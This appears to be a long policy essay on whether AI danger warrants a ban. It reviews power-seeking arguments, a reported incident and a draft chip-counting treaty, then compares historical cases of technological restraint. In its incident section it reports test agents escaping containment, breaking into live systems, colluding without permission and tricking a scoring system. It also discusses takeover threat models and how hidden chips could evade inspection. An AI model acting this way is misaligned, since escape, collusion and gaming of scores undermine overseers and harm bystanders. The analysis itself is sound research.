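In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that someone who wants to misuse a technology doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt it. They still prefer resilience, such as helping hospitals and power grids find their security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that gradual effects so far do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. It still says their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down would weaken defenses while adversaries raced ahead. Someone can therefore accept that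 AI is exceptionally dangerous and still oppose a halt.

### Whether AI would seek power

Thorstad disputes the steps about bad goals and power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument. Both steps depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, because survival, money and influence help with almost any goal.

Thorstad agrees that power is useful but denies that this makes it worth getting by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith's argument requires AI agents to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad calls this stronger claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and finds no good argument for it.

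Thorstad doubts that faulty training supplies one, because the examples involve very simple systems whose errors were nowhere near extreme enough. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for minimizing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

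Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and settle in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Four put the highest reward in the room and two put it on shutting down, so most favor staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version, in which the choice that leaves more options open is optimal for at least as many reward arrangements as the alternative. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

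Thorstad mainly objects that counting possible goals does not show which goals training will produce. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The theorem would then predict that agents tend to choose Dreamland over the room. If that prediction is good, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever agent would see that Dreamland is little different from being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

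This is a strong criticism of the theorem as evidence for catastrophe, but it is much weaker as evidence of safety. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an earlier version of Thorstad's case, like related work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, is mainly negative and does not claim to give a comprehensive argument against power-seeking. If decisions have to rest on the best current estimate of the risk, as Bostrom argues, finding a flaw in a proof of danger should lower that estimate, but not to zero. The conversation with GPT-4o is also weak evidence of safety. It shows that a model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes one, which is easier than behaving well during a long task that rewards success.

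### AI agents that entered real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their testing environment. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* recounts that they had broken into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) summarizes an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated without permission, and that agents had worked together for days to trick the test's scoring system. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that companies may not report such events, citing a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software,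 and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The Hugging Face break-in weakens both skeptical arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems to prove reliable in harmless settings before anyone trusts them with important work, but here the test led to the harm. Thorstad's examples of bad behavior came from toy systems, whereas these agents were highly capable and almost certainly able to explain why attacking a bystander is wrong. They also coordinated on a large scale without being asked.

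But the agents were taking a hacking test, so an attack on a computer system was not a sign of a general desire for power. Nothing in the inquiry's summary suggests that they wanted to disempower humanity. Scientific American reports that the damage disclosed so far is limited. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security, told the magazine that such tests had been routine for years and that the models had become powerful enough for failures to affect real systems. He expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety.

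Recorded Future, a security company, blames poor governance and warns against inflated claims. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, writes that the model was "doing exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated". This is less comforting than it sounds, because Bostrom's paperclip maker would also do exactly what its designers told it to.

The incident is good evidence that capable agents can pursue a narrow goal recklessly and that a leading laboratory can fail to contain them. It provides little evidence that such agents could defeat all human resistance, which extinction would require. It should raise estimates of the danger somewhat, especially among people who thought this sort of failure happened only in science fiction. Premise 1 remains unproven, but skeptics have not shown that the risk is small enough to ignore.

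### The great downside dilemma

People who agree on the size of the danger may still disagree about whether to accept it, because the same machine might also bring enormous benefits. Baum calls this the "great downside dilemma", in which a gamble would greatly improve the human condition if it worked but could end civilization if it failed. He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most comfortable people would refuse, but someone who was broke and unable to pay for medical treatment might play.

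Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Baum applies this method to an AGI with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of doubling the human population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population is the same whether or not the AGI is turned on, so an analyst who counted only people would be indifferent. With a 51 percent chance of success, the same analyst would recommend turning it on. Baum then considers larger gains. If success multiplied the population by a thousand, the calculation would favor turning the AGI on at any chance of success above 0.1 percent, even if extinction was almost certain.

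Few people would follow that advice. Governments can tolerate some losses in ordinary policy because they make many decisions, and the winners from one can compensate the losers. After an extinction, nobody is left to compensate and there are no later decisions to make up the loss. Anyone doing the calculation must also judge whether people who might one day exist can make up for the deaths of people alive now. When the possible gains and losses are astronomically large, a small change in the probabilities can reverse the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody has a set of similar past events from which to calculate those probabilities.

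A rule against ever gambling with human survival would make the arithmetic unnecessary. Baum leans toward a similar rule for geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. He thinks it may be best to endure global warming if geoengineering could destroy civilization. But the rule doesn't help when refusing the gamble also puts survival at risk, as in his example of a 50 percent risk with AGI and a 60 percent risk without it. The break-even model can handle that example because it compares only the risks of catastrophe, but for the same reason it can't be used to decide how much ordinary hardship people should accept to be slightly safer.

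Baum concludes from the desperate gambler that reducing poverty, pollution and the threat of war would make a dangerous AGI less tempting, because people with tolerable lives have less reason to take the risk. He is less sure about giving up the technologies that lead to AGI, because that might mean losing much of modern computing, and a civilization without computers might have poor long-term prospects.

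## Could every researcher be stopped?

Many critics of a ban think it would fail because somebody would build the technology anyway. How much one violator matters depends on the technology. Bostrom gives ozone-destroying chemicals as an example where an imperfect ban is enough. Stopping 95 percent of their production prevents about 95 percent of the damage. But if a hundred laboratories want to build a replicator that can live in the wild, stopping ninety-five of them may not prevent any of the damage.

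AI could resemble either case. An illegal chatbot or hacking program does limited harm, and people can respond to it. A superintelligence able to overcome all resistance would be like the replicator, because a single one could cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) compares controlling superintelligence with controlling nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. A ban on superintelligence would fail if four countries built one anyway.

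Some nanotechnology devices are likewise more dangerous than others. The world could tolerate an illegal desktop factory that cannot copy itself, but perhaps not a replicator that feeds on plants, unless defenses were already in place. A ban therefore has to be complete only for the most dangerous devices, but nobody knows how close researchers can safely come to building them.

### Why someone might always continue

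Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), gives a general reason to expect bans to fail eventually. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A useful capability attracts inventors in every generation, and there is often more than one way to reach it. But the conjecture has no timetable and is compatible with a delay of two hundred years, so it counts against permanent relinquishment much more than against a moratorium.

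Sotala and Yampolskiy were similarly pessimistic about outlawing AGI in their 2015 survey of proposals. They knew of no case in which humanity had permanently given up a general technology with so many uses, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect that to change, so they did not consider relinquishment viable. Their conclusion also concerns a permanent ban.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky classified strategies by whether they need unanimous cooperation, majority cooperation, or only a capable local group. Persuading every AI researcher in the world to stop is a unanimous strategy. A single defector can defeat a strategy of this kind, and Yudkowsky considered such strategies unworkable. A majority strategy, such as passing a law, can work if its supporters have enough time. A local strategy needs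 only one team with enough talent and money to finish a particular task.

Groups that defy a halt need not be malicious. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper of that name. Suppose several well-meaning groups can each carry out a project that would do harm. Each estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive, so the most optimistic group's estimate determines whether the project happens. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero, each group has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. With five independent groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58 percent.

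The same arithmetic applies when each group is very unlikely to proceed. If each of N independent groups has a probability p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 100 groups with a 1 percent chance each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Groups able to proceed | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
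| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |

These figures assume that the groups decide independently. Real researchers read the same papers and watch one another, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If all 100 groups always made the same choice, the chance of at least one violation would be only 1 percent. But the table covers a single round of decisions, and a long ban has to survive many. If five groups each had a 1 percent chance of breaking the ban every year, the chance of at least one violation in fifty years would be 92 percent.

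In one case from biology, a single team decided for everyone. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half the vaccinated ones, and they soon published their work. Bostrom cited the case because a similar change might make smallpox deadlier, and he found it hard to see how anyone could contain information from open research.

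A government can reduce both numbers in the formula. Penalties and professional disapproval make each group less willing to proceed, and controlling essential equipment reduces the number of groups that can. If each capable group has a 1 percent chance of proceeding, cutting their number from 100 to five lowers the chance that at least one proceeds from 63 to about 5 percent.

### An agreement based on counting chips

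Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the high-speed memory. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, used these facts to draft an international agreement in November 2025. If it worked, a ban under it would depend mainly on the United States, China and the companies that supply the chips, rather than on every researcher's cooperation.

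Scher and colleagues would limit the total number of computing operations used to train a model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as many as they would allow.

| Type of training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Anyone may proceed without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers must report the run, use approved methods and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
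| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Prohibited |

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register anything. Each country would give the new authority a list of its chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Owners would need permission to move chips, and a broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors confirmed its destruction. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

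Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. They could measure power use, watch the building with tamper-proof cameras and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would make large-scale training impractical but still permit ordinary use of existing AI, because training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

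Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research into much more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Medical AI and other specialized applications would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so watching the people best able to build a frontier model seems feasible. Watching everyone who might contribute is much less realistic, because about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

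Countries would first respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data center by military force. The draft forbids permanent occupation and using an attack as a pretext to change a country's government. But attacking a nuclear power's data center could still start a war, so the threat would be much more credible against small countries than against the two that matter most.

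The draft's inspection rules also have a weakness. Officials could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Its rival would then have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, which the draft encourages both countries to use. Intelligence and military data centers could also get lighter inspections to protect their secrets, although a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it there.

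### Could inspectors find enough of the chips?

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with 10,000 or more H100 chips from their buildings, power use and public records. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million working H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so inspectors would have to look far beyond the best-known laboratories. A register covering 99.99 percent of the total capacity would still omit the equivalent of about 1,600 H100s.

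At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a thousand hidden chips would perform 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed limit, in about four months, and 10²⁶ in a little over three years. A secret project of this size could not keep up with today's largest companies, but those companies would have stopped under a ban.

Better technology could make inspections more reliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs. A cheater would have to evade all of them. But engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring inside chips to take two to five years to develop, so an agreement signed now would have to start with people monitoring the data centers in person.

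Some proposals would measure capabilities instead of chips. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's figures. A limit on loss would catch a model that became more capable through better algorithms, which a limit on computing would miss. However, Kaplan notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

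Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These evaluators could notice forbidden research that a count of chips would miss. But this plan and Pachocki's both depend on companies agreeing to take part, so they would do little to stop a secret laboratory.

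### How long a computing limit would hold

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported.

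The news quickly worried supporters of computing limits. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous too. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. He pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest models may have taken more than 10²⁶.

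Any fixed limit on computing weakens as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then used three families of Llama models, with the training method held constant within each family, to estimate how much capability rises with more computing alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

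Suppose a model takes C operations today, the legal limit is T, and the computing required falls by a factor of g each year. A developer who obeys the limit could match that model after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

years. If C is 10²⁶, T is 10²⁴ and g is 6, the answer is about 2.6 years.

| Yearly fall in the computing required | To match a model that took 10²⁶ operations | To match a model that took 10²⁵ operations |
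|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |

The threefold rate is the older estimate that Scher and colleagues used. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because the Llama families give such different results. The 1.5-fold row is a guess at what might happen if limits on research worked fairly well.

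Building a superintelligence is a different task from matching a 2026 model. If it would take 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, a limit of 10²⁴ would hold for about five years at the sixfold rate and almost 23 years at the 1.5-fold rate. Nobody knows how many operations it would really take, but the draft needs its limits on research because a computing limit without them would probably hold for years rather than decades.

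Ho and colleagues also estimate how fast capability would grow if developers kept training frontier models but never increased the computing they used. Better algorithms alone would raise it by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 units for the frontier as a whole. Capping computing at today's level would therefore slow progress by a little under half.

A low limit may last longer than the table suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method saves only about 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assumed equal gains at every scale because they lacked the data to test that assumption. If small runs benefit less, developers who stay under the limit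 will be further behind the old frontier than the formula implies.

The authorities could also keep lowering the limit, but they would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. To offset sixfold yearly gains, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall below a single H100 within two years. Inspectors would then be searching for powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind modern language models alone cut the computing required about sevenfold.

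### Models that people have already downloaded

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and run the model privately, so the model cannot be recalled even with a register of chips. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many had released the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using such models, and they try only to stop large modifications.

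Even that would be difficult, because sixteen H100s, which an owner would not have to register, could perform the 10²³ operations allowed for further training in about ten weeks. Someone who continued for another ten weeks would break the rule using a legal cluster. The draft's limit on new models is harder to exceed this way, because the same chips would need two years to reach it.

Advances since 2025 have made downloaded models a greater problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought that running existing AI could not contribute much to creating superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic now says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. A ban that took effect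 today would therefore have to stop people from using AI for forbidden research, which slow cables do not prevent.

The draft is most convincing as a way to prevent anyone from openly training a much larger model in the next few years. It would leave far fewer groups able to continue, which is what countering the unilateralist's curse requires. But it would become less likely to hold each year that algorithms improved, and Scher and colleagues want it to last for decades if necessary. They acknowledge that governments might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

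### Nanotechnology has no equivalent of the chip

Inspectors searching for a secret nanotechnology project would not know what to look for, since a replicator might not need rare materials or a large plant. Today's experiments in Ottawa need special microscopes and temperatures near absolute zero, so governments could in principle track laboratories with that equipment. But scientists use similar microscopes for many harmless purposes, and nobody knows whether the first assembler will come from this line of work or from biochemistry.

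A ban on nanotechnology research would become harder to enforce once someone had built an assembler that could make parts for more assemblers. Its owner would no longer need outside suppliers, whereas a secret AI laboratory still has to get its chips from somewhere. The assembler's designs could also spread as computer files. Before anyone had built an assembler, when a ban would be easiest to enforce, governments would have the least evidence that they needed it.

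Nanotechnology is currently safer because progress is slow, but stopping the research would be hard. A ban on advanced AI might help keep progress slow. Bostrom expected superintelligence to speed up nanotechnology greatly, and Scher and colleagues list advanced nanotechnology among the dangers that superintelligence might create. Chip inspections could therefore delay both technologies, but they would do little to stop a small team working on assemblers without advanced AI.

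### Would governments agree to a ban?

The public supports a ban more than the companies' behavior might suggest. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent said developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so it had an interest in the result. The 64 percent also includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept a moratorium, and the survey could not show how many would still agree if a ban raised prices or gave China a lead.

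Some business leaders have also become more willing to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Agreement among the leading companies on a slower pace would make regulation easier, but it would fall far short of an agreement to stop.

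A halt by the United States alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about others, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates, made in 2025, explain why the draft puts the two countries in joint control and then tries to bring in everyone else.

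The United States would have to give up its lead, and China would have to accept foreign inspectors while it was still behind. Each would suspect the other of hiding chips. American export controls on AI chips have given officials some practice in tracking them, but have also encouraged China to build its own supply chain, which would be harder for outsiders to monitor. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is a further difficulty because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

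If the treaty is worthless unless every country joins, each holdout can also demand major concessions for joining. Bostrom warned that such bargaining could make it impossible to get every country to join, even if all of them would be better off with the treaty. The draft tries to discourage refusal by allowing only members to buy AI chips. That would put heavy pressure on most countries, but less on one that could make its own.

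Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose to start with transparency measures and add stronger controls as support grows. Countries have usually built up arms control this way, but it may be too slow. If the sixfold annual estimate is right, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 8,000 during five years of negotiation.

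An accident might bring about a ban on AI research sooner. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), treat such a ban as one way humanity might survive and consider accidents as a route to it. The accident would have to be bad enough to frighten rival governments into cooperating, yet leave them able to act. People would also have to blame the technology itself. After the Hugging Face break-in, many experts blamed poor management or a badly designed test. A government that accepts such an explanation will ask for better tests before it gives up AI.

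A disaster could make a ban harder to achieve. If one country's AI crippled another's power grid, the victim might decide that it needed stronger AI to defend itself. Supporters of a ban would have a better chance if they had already worked out the inspections and persuaded some officials on both sides, because frightened governments tend to adopt existing plans. Relying on an accident would still be reckless, because nobody can control how much harm it does.

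## What the record of restrained technologies shows

Sotala and Yampolskiy knew of no technology with many uses that humanity had permanently given up. Some opponents of a ban go further and claim that nobody ever stops a useful technology at all.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied with a list of about ten kinds of technology that she guessed were economically valuable but had advanced far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

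Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed what mold did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939, even though nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. She complains that people who worry about AI tend to treat any economic pressure as unlimited, and so see no value in a halt that can't last forever. She also observes that countries with quite different cultures have often settled on similar restrictions without any explicit agreement.

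Her list is a set of guesses, and it is better evidence that technologies can be delayed than that they can be prevented. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, while France built dozens of reactors. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noting that every American state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. That shows governments can burden almost any activity, but the exams haven't stopped Americans from getting haircuts.

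### Two searches for cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has looked for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching earlier writing, then chose promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger has completed three case studies, and *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarizes them.

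Geoengineering involves the largest sums. Cooling the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

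Korzekwa attributes much of the restraint to social norms, which can be strong and still depend on a few people. Geoengineering research was close to taboo until 2006, when the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. Within two years, the number of geoengineering papers had grown more than twentyfold. Restricting a technology's use can also hold back its development. Nuclear reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reversed the trend.

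The researchers picked promising examples, so the studies can't show how often people resist such temptations. Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. A company that builds a reactor instead of a coal plant can't charge for the lives it saves, and no single country would receive all the benefits of a cooler planet. AI developers can sell what they make, and Korzekwa expects them to capture more of its value.

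In a comment on the forum LessWrong, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas put his list at about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, many of which need much more investigation. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. For centuries English investors neglected mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

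The sawmills have little bearing on a ban on AI, which would have to be deliberate. Maas finds that many projects ended because they looked too expensive, unworkable or redundant, or because officials were fighting one another. Only a few seem to have ended because of genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Far fewer than 160 of the cases are therefore precedents for a ban. Maas still concludes that restraint has been more common than one would predict from rational self-interest, and more common than people expected at the time.

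### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying tumor virus genes or new antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded rules. Riskier experiments required stricter containment, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded.

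Nobody has documented a breach of the pause itself, but in 1977 it emerged that researchers in San Francisco had broken the guidelines by cloning a rat insulin gene using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH soon began to relax its rules. By 1982 doctors could prescribe human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The guidelines have lasted much longer than the pause. In August 2026 the NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026).

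Asilomar is a good precedent for a short moratorium. It lasted about seven months, involved a fairly small group of specialists who were not trying to give up genetic engineering, and ended when they had agreed on safety rules.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty did not set up an inspectorate to check that they comply.

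The Soviet Union was among the original sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it expanded its biological weapons program at about the time the treaty took effect. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization, and tens of thousands of people took part. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

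The Biological Weapons Convention helped make biological weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to having any. But the largest known biological weapons program operated in violation of the convention. A ban on AI or nanotechnology that relied only on promises could be violated in the same way.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted international inspections of their nuclear material.

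In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that governments started or considered. If each belonged to a different country, 22 to 29 of them, roughly three-quarters, left no arsenal that exists today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Some governments gave up on nuclear weapons because of cost or because an ally promised to protect them, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only reason for their restraint. Inspections have also failed. Iraq, a member of the treaty, hid a large weapons program that inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined, cheated, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty slowed the spread of the bomb only after it had been invented, and the countries that had it went on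 to build far more powerful ones.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, and dozens of countries responded by banning human reproductive cloning. The United Nations adopted a declaration in 2005, but there is no binding worldwide treaty, and the United States has no federal ban. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, still nobody has documented the birth of a cloned human, although Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys in 2018. Animal cloning often fails, which has probably deterred doctors as much as the law has.

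Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo that the resulting person can pass on to children. The organizers of an international summit declared in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to attempt this in patients before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting such embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to protect them from HIV. A third child from the experiment was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China has since made such work a specific crime.

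The world learned of the births from a journalist and from He Jiankui himself. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not made them public. His punishment probably deterred others, and the risk of harm fell mainly on three children. Unlike a norm of this kind, a ban on a destructive replicator might not survive a single violation.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is a test of whether people can give up a technology before anyone has built it. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but living things almost always use only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use only the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one because all those molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory.

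According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria might fail to stop mirror bacteria because they evolved to recognize natural ones. Mirror bacteria could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and most antibiotics would not work against them. The expected benefits of creating them are small. They could produce mirror molecules, which show promise as drugs, but chemists may be able to make enough of those molecules without the bacteria.

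In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Two of them wrote in *Think Global Health* that some of the group had spent years working toward the technology.

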